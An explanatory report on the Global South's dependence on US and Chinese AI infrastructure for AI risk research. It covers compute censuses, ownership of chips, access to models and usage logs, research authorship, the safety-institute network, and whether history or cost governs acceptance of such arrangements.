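# Global South dependence on wealthier states for AI research infrastructure, and the history behind trust in such arrangements

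## What AI risk research needs and what dependence means

AI risk research is work to find, measure or reduce the harms that artificial intelligence can cause. It ranges from checking whether a chatbot gives safe answers in Kiswahili to tracing the calculations that led a model to give a false answer. Nearly all of it relies on chips, data and access to AI models, which together make up its infrastructure. Companies in the United States and China own most of the chips and the strongest models, so researchers elsewhere usually work with equipment or software that someone in another country controls. This raises practical questions for poorer countries, many of them former colonies, and also the political question of whether they will accept such an arrangement at all.

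### Terms

The Global South is a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 130 of them, leaving out China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore. People disagree about whether China belongs in the group. Its government calls it a developing country, but Chinese companies build some of the world's strongest AI models and offer them abroad, so in AI China belongs mostly with the suppliers.

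Compute means the chips, data centres and power used to train, run or study AI models. The chips are mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to write.

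A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it answers a question. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and nobody can recall the weights after their release. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service and on the owner's terms. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, and the differences among the closed levels matter for research. Some owners offer only an app. Others offer an API, which lets a researcher's own program send thousands of requests, and a few also let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

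An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Some have "security" in their names instead, including Britain's, founded in 2023, and the one Germany decided to create only in June 2026 (Wählisch, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, 2026). The institutes' international network has ten members. Kenya is the only one from the Global South in the member list in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

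### Five kinds of research and what they use

Testing a model's answers in a local language takes the least equipment. Researchers write prompts, including some that a safe model should refuse, and have speakers of the language grade the replies. These tests are needed because developers often design safety filters in English, as *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) explains, while many users in the Global South write in languages with little digital text or mix two languages in a sentence. Kenya's institute tested models in Kiswahili during a joint exercise with other institutes. Its results, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), include answers partly in English, misread prompts and refusals that varied in quality.

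Such a test runs on the supplier's machines, so the scarce input is local knowledge. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at a summit in India, in a session covered in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). When a pregnant woman in Malawi reports that her waters have broken, her words translate literally as having thrown away water, and a model that lacks the context will miss the emergency.

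Fees for a test of this size are small but vary widely by model. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that running GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, cost $81 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and about $1 on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. These are April 2025 prices for models that newer ones have since surpassed, and they exclude translators' and graders' wages.

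An audit of a deployed system examines a product already in use, such as a model that a child-welfare office consults. The auditor must at least be able to query the system and see its outputs, which specialists call black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this access, because the evidence then concerns the specific system and the auditor can repeat queries at will. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need more. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the weights and the model's internal activity, attack the model more effectively and fine-tune it. What they call outside-the-box access lets the auditor also read the documentation, the training data and the developer's own test results.

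Auditors in poorer countries may struggle to obtain even the minimum they need. The systems that *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) assesses run on cloud services and models governed from other hemispheres, and foreign companies develop, host and update most of the consumer systems it covers in Latin America and the Caribbean. European regulators also deal with systems that companies build in one place and that affect people in another. The paper attributes the difference to leverage, because a government that hosts none of the compute has little power to make a foreign vendor open its files.

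Interpretability research studies a model's internals to find the patterns of activity behind its answers. Researchers need the model's weights for this, because queries alone are not enough. They must either get the owner's permission or use an open-weight model, and they need enough GPUs to hold the model in memory and run it. A small model fits on one machine, but the largest do not. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the vast majority of nations cannot host a frontier model.

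In training experiments, researchers change how a model is trained and observe the effects. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that removing harmful examples from the training data can block malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add afterwards. Researchers could learn this only by training models with and without those examples, not by questioning a finished model. The cost of such experiments depends almost entirely on scale. Many universities can afford to fine-tune a small open-weight model, but very few organisations anywhere can afford to train a leading model from scratch. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examines an intermediate option, which is whether Brazil and Mexico could train usable models below the frontier by running less advanced chips for longer. This would avoid the need for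 the newest hardware but take more time and electricity, and weak grids may limit the electricity supply.

Pre-release tests check a frontier model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Only the developer can give testers access, since the model is not yet on sale. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that even Britain's institute has no legal power to demand access and relies on the companies' goodwill.

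Much of this testing now concerns agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and published prices for agent tests give a rough idea of the fees. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or a little under two dollars a run. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through a common set of programming tasks at several hundred dollars, and through a longer set at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. Teams usually need more than one pass because they have to test again when they change their prompt or software. *The Price of Progress* (2025) concludes that such costs are shutting out academic and independent testers and leaving the work to private firms, which publish only some of their findings.

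| Research | Compute | Data | Model access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in local languages | Very little | Prompts and graders in the language | Queries | $1 to $81 per question set in 2025, before wages, from *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* |
| Audits of deployed systems | Little | Records of the system's use and effects | Queries at least; ideally weights and documents | No general figure; largely staff time |
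| Studies of internals | GPUs that can hold the model | Modest | Weights | No general figure; depends on model size |
| Training experiments | From one machine to a large data centre | Large amounts of text, or a small set for fine-tuning | Weights, or none when training from scratch | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, from Bengio and colleagues |
| Pre-release tests | Little to moderate | Specialised tasks, some of them secret | The developer's consent | Several hundred to over $2,200 per pass on comparable public tests, from *EarlyEval* |

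A lack of money for chips is therefore the main obstacle to only some of this work. A university with a few thousand dollars and good native speakers can test a public model in its own language, but it could not buy access to a pre-release test at any price.

### Four kinds of dependence

Dependence is reliance on a supplier that the user cannot replace quickly or at bearable cost. By this definition, a laboratory that rents GPUs from one cloud company is not dependent on it if the laboratory could move to another next week.

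The most familiar form of dependence is on hardware located abroad. A researcher in a country without suitable chips rents them over the internet, and the law of the host country applies to the machines. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that outside decisions can restrict compute, as export controls and sanctions have already shown. Export controls require a company to get a government's permission before supplying a technology abroad.

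Hosting the machines domestically reduces dependence less than it seems to. If a foreign company owns the data centre, that company still decides who may use the chips and when to repair or replace them. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that judging control by where data is stored can overstate it, because real autonomy also depends on ownership and supply chains. Even a state that owns its data centre will probably have imported the chips. The options range from full independence to what *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes as managed interdependence with foreign providers.

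Access to a model can depend on permission as well as hardware, and someone other than the model's owner may decide whether to grant it. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the US government was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Users of an open-weight model don't need this kind of permission for the version they have downloaded, but they still need chips to run it and have no right to the next version.

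The last kind of dependence is on other people's findings. A health ministry that cannot test a model must take someone else's word that it is safe, often the seller's. Komaitis (2026) warns in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that governments generally may end up relying on the companies they regulate for the evidence they need to regulate them. Eswatini has launched a standards centre partly to reduce dependence on external assessments, according to Omelo in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*.

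A single arrangement can combine several of these. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that offers grants, model credits and technical help to health, education and economic programmes in low- and middle-income countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* praises the ambition and the public datasets but raises concerns about concentration, because many services would run on one commercial model, the vendor's own benchmarks would be the measure of quality, and it is uncertain what would happen after the subsidy ends.

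Most wealthy countries depend on foreign suppliers too. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said in a February 2026 session transcribed by Digital Watch that the "global north" of AI is "two countries and a few companies". Britain's dependence became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. Britain had an established testing relationship to restore, which most Global South governments lack.

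### Two rival claims

People often appeal to history when predicting whether poorer countries will accept such dependence. Global Voices' *The AI divide* argues that the machines of the Industrial Revolution enriched the North and worsened exploitation in the South, and that the resulting scepticism about Northern technology now extends to AI. The essay also cites later grievances, including oil deals that gave Nigeria, Angola and Gabon an unequal share of the revenue and kept them reliant on foreign expertise. This is thin evidence of how countries will behave. The essay describes intense scepticism at a 2025 conference on AI in Africa, where the question of who benefits dominated the discussion. But people can ask that question because of where the data centres are today, without thinking of the nineteenth century, and they can still agree to a contract after asking it.

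The rival claim is that governments and researchers take the most useful service they can afford, whatever they think of the supplier's past. *The Open-Weight Paradox* assumes something similar when it predicts that tight restrictions on access will send users to providers outside Western regulation. Abungu and colleagues list high trust in technology among the vulnerabilities of Global South countries, which is hard to reconcile with general scepticism. But people can trust a tool without trusting the company or government able to switch it off.

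Much of what countries do, such as turning down expensive access or taking the only access on offer, fits both the claim that history governs their choices and the claim that cost does. The informative case is a cheap and useful offer from a supplier with a bad record. A country will accept it if cost governs, and will refuse it or pay more for something of its own if history does. Even a refusal needs careful interpretation, because a government may treat a past cut-off as evidence about the future and not as an injury. A buyer who fears that the supplier will change the terms once the buyer has invested, known as hold-up, has an ordinary financial reason to stay away.

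Thigo's remarks partly support each side. He asked for compute for researchers in poorer countries and wanted to work with the frontier companies, but he also supported countries building their own capabilities. He objected to a handful of institutions defining which harms count and what safe performance means. A government could share that objection and still rent chips from an American company for years, while refusing to take the company's word that a model is safe.

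## Counts of chips, data centres and data by country

Thigo's remark that the "global north" of AI is two countries and a few companies is roughly right, but its accuracy depends on what one counts. The United States has a fifth of the total by one count and three-quarters by another. Both counts are valid, because an AI chip's location, owner, maker and user are often in different countries.

### The Oxford censuses

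*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map where cloud companies keep the AI chips they rent to the public. In October 2023, the researchers checked the websites and customer pages of three American companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Customers choose a cloud region, a group of linked data centres near a named city, and different regions offer different chips. The researchers recorded which regions offered any of five Nvidia chips and found only three: the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100, then the newest and most powerful.

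One classification sorted countries by what their chips were good for. Compute North countries hosted chips suited to training AI models. Compute South countries hosted chips more useful for inference, which means running an already trained model. Compute Desert countries hosted no AI chips in the public cloud.

At that time, 39 countries had at least one cloud region, and 30 of them had one with GPUs. China had 27 GPU regions, the United States had 22, and all other countries together had 52. Only nine regions offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Apart from China, India was the only Global South country with A100s, in a single region. Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, South Africa and several others had V100s and nothing newer.

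The census labels only partly match the division between rich and poor countries. Switzerland and Taiwan had nothing newer than the V100 either. Belgium, Norway and the United Arab Emirates had cloud regions with no GPUs, which put them in the Compute Desert along with most of Africa. A university in Oslo can probably afford to rent chips in Sweden or Ireland, so being in the Desert limits it less than it would a university in Malawi.

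The method counts a region with a handful of GPUs the same as a region with thousands, a large gap that Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge. Cloud companies treat the quantities as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed would or could give a number. The interviewees generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type, so the census probably understates the American lead. It also leaves out Google's own AI chips.

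Export controls explain why Chinese regions had no H100s, but not why Brazilian regions had none. One suggestion from the interviews is that new chips go first to North America, where Nvidia's distribution is strongest, and reach other markets later. If so, part of the gap is a delay. Someone fine-tuning a small model can tolerate a delay of a few years much more easily than someone studying the newest models.

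In a later, broader study, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, the same three researchers (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguish three things a government might mean by wanting its own compute: chips on its territory, data centres owned by its own companies, and chips from its own vendors. They added three European cloud companies to the original six, and the nine together had about 70% of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the 225 cloud regions had AI chips, and these regions were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suited to training, and the other nine could offer only inference.

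Of the 132 regions, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. American companies ran 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to a 2025 New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. Of the 19 sites that Chinese companies ran abroad, 16 used chips from Nvidia, an American company.

In this later study Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips in the public cloud, and South Africa the only African one. The 2023 census had also found GPUs in Argentina, Chile and Peru. Cloud companies may have retired their old V100s, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted, so the two censuses don't reliably show a trend.

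### South Africa at three levels

South Africa had three cloud regions in 2023, one of them with V100 chips, which made it a Compute South country. Its government therefore has rentable AI hardware under the authority of its own inspectors and courts, which almost every other African government lacks.

South Africa does badly on ownership because none of the nine companies in the later study is South African. Whichever of them runs the machines therefore also answers to a foreign government. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that the United States and China both have laws requiring their companies to hand over data on request, wherever they store it.

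Nvidia, an American company, sells the V100. South Africa's reliance on a foreign chip vendor is common, because almost every country buys from the same few firms. Even the United States depends on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The poor result on ownership partly reflects the researchers' choice of nine large companies, none of them African. They concede that smaller local providers may add meaningful capacity. Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, planned to spend $500 million on five data centres across Africa, according to the NZ Herald article. African ownership would improve the result at only one level. Cassava buys its chips from Nvidia, has Google as an investor and expects to meet only 10% to 20% of the region's demand.

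Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, using news articles, government announcements and industry reports up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a stated AI purpose, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by value. A government that only counts the data centres on its soil can easily underestimate the foreign share of investment, because foreign companies tend to run the largest ones.

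These percentages are rough because the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. Chinese companies operated 8% of projects and 5% of the value, but these figures are probably too low because China publishes little. Their presence abroad is concentrated in countries such as Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh, so the average is a poor guide to whom a particular government depends on. Zambia's government, for example, may have to consider mainly China, while Mexico's may have to consider mainly the United States.

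### Shares of the world's AI compute

The shares in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, about three-quarters for the United States and 15% for China, come from a 2025 dataset by the research group Epoch AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, gave the same shares in July 2026. These shares cover the 500 largest AI supercomputers, not all AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly reported that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. All three sources are probably repeating one estimate, so their agreement adds little evidence, and the estimate is now more than a year old.

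Epoch AI has since counted by owner instead of location. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share had been 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The remaining quarter or so includes the compute owned by smaller American cloud companies and AI developers, Europe, Japan and the Gulf, so the Global South's share must be far below a quarter.

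The two estimates of China's share, 15% and 5%, differ because they measure different things at different times. The 15% figure covers large machines located in China. The 5% figure covers chips that Chinese companies bought, in machines of any size, and excludes smuggled chips and anything those companies rent abroad. Epoch AI also found that China's share had fallen over time.

Neither estimate shows who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented compute to the cloud company and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Google's quarter of the world total covers its search and advertising businesses, its own AI research and all its cloud customers. If a laboratory in Nairobi rents a Google chip in Belgium, the chip counts as American by ownership and Belgian by location, and neither estimate records its use in Kenya.

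| What is counted | Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by location | End of 2024 | 20% | 17% | ITPro |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by operator | End of 2024 | 66% | 30% | NZ Herald |
| Computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers | 2025 dataset | 75% | 15% | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| Ownership of leading AI chips | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |

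As of June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of the capacity of co-location data centres, which rent space to several companies at once, according to the World Bank. Upper-middle-income countries had 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. The upper-middle group included China, so the 18% overstates how much capacity countries such as Brazil and South Africa had. The World Bank measured capacity in megawatts of power for all computing, from email servers to AI chips, so the figures don't show AI capacity separately.

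The figures by chip vendor are the most lopsided. Stanford HAI put worldwide AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, with over 60% of it from Nvidia and much of the remainder from Google and Amazon. Huawei is the obvious alternative for a country that wants to avoid American chips, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that it will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Dependence is therefore hardest to escape in chips, because a country can find another data centre provider more easily than another chipmaker.

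### Whether Brazil and Mexico could train their own models

Small shares don't prove that a country has too little for its purposes. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* asks how much compute a useful national model would take. The target was a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about a tenth of the computation behind GPT-4. The study fixed the total at 3 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and compared H100s with older A100s, over 90 days and over 150 days. The number of chips comes from a simple formula:

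chips = total operations ÷ (training time in seconds × peak operations per second per chip × 0.552)

The formula includes the last factor because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The study rates an H100 at 2,000 trillion operations a second and an A100 at 312 trillion. Part of that difference comes from running the H100 at lower numerical precision. The formula gives about 350 H100s or 2,240 A100s for a 90-day run, and about 210 H100s or 1,340 A100s for a 150-day run. The paper's text attaches the figure of 350 to the longer run, apparently by mistake. 350 H100s are about one fifty-thousandth of the world total.

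The estimated cost was $8 million to $14 million with H100s and about $20 million to $33 million with A100s. The older A100s are cheaper individually, but a country needs over six times as many of them. Buying them can therefore help when new chips are scarce, but it doesn't save money. All four options cost less than the study's ceiling of $52 million, a figure taken from the first-year investment in a Mexican public internet programme.

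Electricity was a minor expense, at under $400,000 in every case, but getting enough power from the grid could be a problem. The 90-day run on A100s would draw up to 1.49 megawatts. The study puts the practical limit for an urban industrial park or university zone at about 1 megawatt, above which a project may need new equipment and permits. Stretching the run to 150 days would cut the draw by two-fifths, to about 0.9 megawatts. Total electricity use would stay about the same, since the number of operations would not change.

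The cost estimates need some caution. Brazil charges a 16% duty on imported GPUs and Mexico charges none, yet the paper's totals for the two countries are almost identical, so the paper seems to have left out the duty. Adding it would bring Brazil's most expensive option to about $38 million, which is still within the budget. The efficiency factor matters more, because a country would need twice as many chips if they achieved only half the assumed efficiency. The 90-day A100 option would then cost about $65 million and exceed the budget, while both H100 options would stay within it.

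The estimates also cover only hardware and electricity for one successful run. They leave out salaries, text collection, failed attempts and the testing a model needs before a ministry can use it. Risk research often needs several runs. But the chips would still be there afterwards, and a cluster that can train a model of this size can run many smaller experiments. The study makes a good case that Brazil and Mexico could afford the hardware, though neither had an H100 or A100 for rent on its territory in the 2023 census. That case doesn't extend to Malawi or Nepal.

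### Text, usage logs and incident reports

Anyone can copy text data, so several countries can hold the same data at once, which isn't true of a chip. But a record of what people ask a chatbot usually exists only on the servers of the company that runs it.

The main problem with text for many languages is scarcity. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that a few languages dominate the data used to train AI models. At the February 2026 session transcribed by Digital Watch, Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub said that Africa has over 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane works on 50 of them. Much of the text in the other languages doesn't exist in digital form; a foreign company isn't withholding it. The people who could write, translate or check it live in the countries concerned, so this is one resource for which AI companies depend on the Global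 South, at least if they want their products to work there.

Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission said in the same session that developers mostly assess their models on English-language tests, and that India lacks suitable tests for its 22 official languages.

Usage logs are a much clearer case of dependence. The company behind a closed model can see what people in Lagos ask, in which languages, and how often the model refuses or misinterprets their requests. Outside researchers can find faults by testing the model with invented questions, but they cannot tell how often real users encounter those faults. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so a few companies have extensive evidence about how AI affects people. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps its own logs.

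Incident reports record harm that has already happened, such as harm to a patient who followed wrong medical advice. The evidence begins with local clinics, journalists and civic groups, but may go unrecorded. Urvashi Aneja of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab argued in the February session that such groups can spot risks that laboratory tests miss. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which she was launching, plans to classify harms related to gender, partly to support a better database of incidents. Even with a local database, only the company could check a complaint against its own logs.

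Leading AI companies addressed this imbalance in the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, which they made at India's AI summit in February 2026. Singh described two promises, to share usage data and to develop measures of how well models perform in multiple languages. Sharing usage data could be valuable, but the term might mean anything from yearly totals for each country to detailed records of conversations. Totals would show how quickly people in Kenya are taking up AI, but not whether it gives Kenyan farmers bad advice. Detailed records could show this, though they would raise privacy problems.

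It is unclear how much usage data the companies have shared since then, or with whom. A day after the announcement, Singh was already asking how to make sure that companies complied. The Global South Network set out to build multilingual tests within a year, with partners that include the Collective Intelligence Project. Those tests would advance the second promise even if the companies did little, but only the companies can fulfil the first, because researchers have no substitute for logs that a company does not share.

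### Renting what a country does not host

A map of data centres is a good guide to which governments can inspect machines or impose rules on them, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues intended, but a poor guide to what researchers can use. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders" and estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. A researcher in a Compute Desert country with a payment card and a decent internet connection may be able to rent chips that are not hosted in Brazil or South Africa.

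Renting computing power causes problems that counts of machines don't record. Qhala, a Kenyan company building a language model for African languages, rents from data centres outside Africa. Its staff crowd their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and connections are faster. The NZ Herald article that describes this also lists high prices, foreign laws and exposure to the decisions of American and Chinese companies. Finding out how often such problems stop research requires researchers' own accounts.

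Cloud censuses also miss equipment that universities own. Nicolás Wolovick runs one of Argentina's most advanced AI computing centres, which uses ageing chips and occupies a converted room at the National University of Córdoba. The centre would not appear in either Oxford study. Including university machines would make the map more accurate but not much more equal. One survey of large supercomputers found that a single Harvard institute had more computing power than all African-owned facilities in Africa combined.

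A count taken today also cannot show whether access will last. The World Bank advises most developing countries to adopt and adapt what others have built, because building from scratch costs too much. It warns in the same chapter that geopolitics could interrupt access and that companies may release fewer open models. The share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

Counts are an even poorer guide to whether people will accept the arrangement. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, an organisation that coordinates digital policy across Africa, has responded to the shortage of compute in two ways, both reasonable. He told the New York Times that the shortage was about "the sovereignty of our digital future". He also said that Africa would "strike a deal with whoever can give access to GPUs".

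## Who does AI risk research, and what is missed when it is done elsewhere

One estimate is that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs, a share that counts of chips don't show. Tsado and Lee (2024) published it in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, a guest post on the United Nations Development Programme's website. Alexander Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes AI in Africa and wants donors to pay for GPUs there. Celina Lee founded Zindi, a platform that runs data-science competitions.

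### Surveys of researchers

The 5% comes from Tsado and Lee's analysis of records of computer use by 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, rather than from a survey. About 1% had GPUs in their own offices. Another 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud, and most of these could afford only about $1,000 a month. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with usage limits.

The figure is therefore the share of Zindi members who own or pay for GPUs, not the share who have enough computing power. According to Tsado and Lee, most of the 4% have too little. Some of the 95% may not need GPUs, since a laptop is often enough for a student entering a first competition or someone checking a chatbot's answers in Hausa. Zindi's members are also not a random sample of African researchers. A professor with a university cluster has less reason to join than a beginner, so the share among professional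 researchers may well be higher than 5%.

The prices in the post also look odd. Tsado and Lee equate $1,000 a month with two hours a day on one A100, or about $17 an hour, but elsewhere they equate $5,000 a month with five hours a day, or about $33 an hour. At $17 an hour, renting the chip continuously for a little over five weeks would cost as much as buying it, based on the hardware budget in the study of Brazil and Mexico. Tsado and Lee may be quoting prices for a machine with several GPUs, in which case $1,000 would buy someone who needs only one GPU much more than two hours a day. African researchers are short of GPUs however these data are interpreted, but 5% is a poor estimate of how many have enough. Brookings, an American think tank, repeated the Zindi figures in an essay on AI safety in Africa without adding new data.

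The Global Center on AI Governance, a research centre in Cape Town, ran an anonymous online questionnaire from April to July 2025 for a study of AI infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries. The study's *Informed Consent Statement* records 91 completed responses from AI practitioners, researchers, company staff and policy-makers. The team found respondents through professional networks, AI research communities and direct approaches to AI organisations.

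The questions covered electricity, internet connections, hardware, cloud services and training data, according to the study's *Data Availability Statement*. The team sorted countries into three income groups and used chi-square tests, which check whether two answers occur together more often than expected by chance. Such a test could check, for example, whether people who report unreliable electricity also tend to report weak AI innovation. But with 91 people, each income group averages about 30, and each test divides them further by their answers, so only a strong association would be detectable.

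The survey's recruitment probably makes conditions look better than they are. The survey covered people already working in AI, so it missed anyone who gave up for lack of a GPU, and people with bad internet connections are less likely to fill in an online form. Its results can be used to identify obstacles that practitioners face, but not to estimate the share of all researchers who face them. The survey also covered AI work in general rather than risk research.

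### Who writes the papers

Publication counts don't depend on who answers a questionnaire, though they miss people who never publish. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers on bias in AI, nearly all from 2015 or later, and recorded the countries where their authors worked. Authors at American institutions contributed to 389 of the papers (56%) and were first authors on 49%. China had the second-highest number of authors and contributed to 60 papers. India contributed to 25, under 4% of the total, which was the most of any country in South Asia, Africa or Latin America.

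The American share of first authors was highest in general research on fairness, at 58%, compared with 45% in health. General research produces the definitions of fairness and standard tests that researchers in medicine or recruitment then borrow. Shrestha and colleagues worry that a definition from one setting will spread to others as if it were universal.

These figures count researchers by where they work, not where they come from, so a Nigerian researcher at Stanford counts as American. The distinction matters more for knowledge of Nigeria than for compute, since that researcher can use Stanford's machines. One of the study's authors has posts both in Nepal and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

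A larger problem is that Shrestha and colleagues searched mainly English-language databases with strong coverage of the Global North, so they undercounted work in regional journals or in languages such as Portuguese. They think better coverage would change the size of the gap but not its direction. That seems right, given that the United States had over fifteen times as many papers as India.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) studied what papers are about rather than where their authors work. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers, accepted by ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025, by their titles and abstracts. Of these, 2,182 were classed as safety research and 4,226 as ethics research. In 2020 only one accepted paper in 200 was about safety, but by 2025 the share had reached 6.4% and was larger than that of ethics research.

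About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements. Around 1% studied people, and even fewer used evidence from deployed systems. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Eight safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

Part of the contrast follows from Silva's definitions, which limited safety to work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems and put most research on social bias under ethics. More than a third of the safety papers are interpretability studies, and researchers tracing how a model does arithmetic have no reason to name a community. The 91 papers that evaluated models for harm or trustworthiness are a fairer test, because that category includes biased and unfair outputs. Race was not a major topic in any of them. Silva used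 only abstracts and so could have missed some discussion in the papers themselves, but probably not a main theme.

Race is an imperfect stand-in for the Global South, since a paper about farmers in Bihar might never mention it. Silva's nearest measure is a category for Global South and decolonial perspectives, which contains 42 of the ethics papers, or 1%. Each paper could have only one main category, so a study of loan decisions in India might be classified under fairness instead. Neither Silva nor Shrestha and colleagues counted how many safety papers came from researchers in the Global South. The American share of bias research may not match the American share of research on interpretability or the testing of dangerous abilities.

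### Which governments belong to the institutes' network

Governments do some risk research themselves, through AI safety institutes. According to Digital Watch, Thigo said in New Delhi in February 2026 that Kenya was the only Global South member of the institutes' international network. His claim matches the ten members that Britain's AI Security Institute named in July (UK AISI, 2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa are not members.

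*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts eleven members, two of them from the Global South, Kenya and Singapore. It defines the Global South by region, so it includes Singapore, which is in Southeast Asia. A definition based on income would exclude Singapore, one of the world's richest countries. The paper's total of eleven doesn't match the British list.

Thigo described the absence of Global South countries from safety discussions as structural exclusion, but the list alone cannot establish that. A country may be absent because nobody invited it, it has no suitable institute, or its government prefers to stay out. India has a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion and hosted the summit where Thigo was speaking, so a general lack of capacity probably does not explain its absence. The reason matters for whether countries accept dependence, because a government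 has chosen to stay out only if it had the option to join.

Membership lets Kenya take part in joint tests, including the Kiswahili exercise. It does less for a Kenyan patient whose clinic uses a chatbot. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that the institutes concentrate on frontier models and have no mandate to monitor systems already in use. Wealthy countries' institutes have the same gap, but those countries usually also have other regulators and a market of private auditors.

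### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Aneja expects many Global South countries to remain without a safety institute in the near term. Her organisation, Digital Futures Lab, launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI on 20 February 2026 so that civic organisations could do part of the work. The other founders include an AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Cape Town centre that ran the infrastructure survey, and ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute.

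At the launch, which Digital Watch transcribed, Aneja announced five projects for the following year:

- tests of AI models in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in a database of incidents
- work on procurement, to help governments set conditions when they buy AI
- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on labour markets
- evaluations of whether generative AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers

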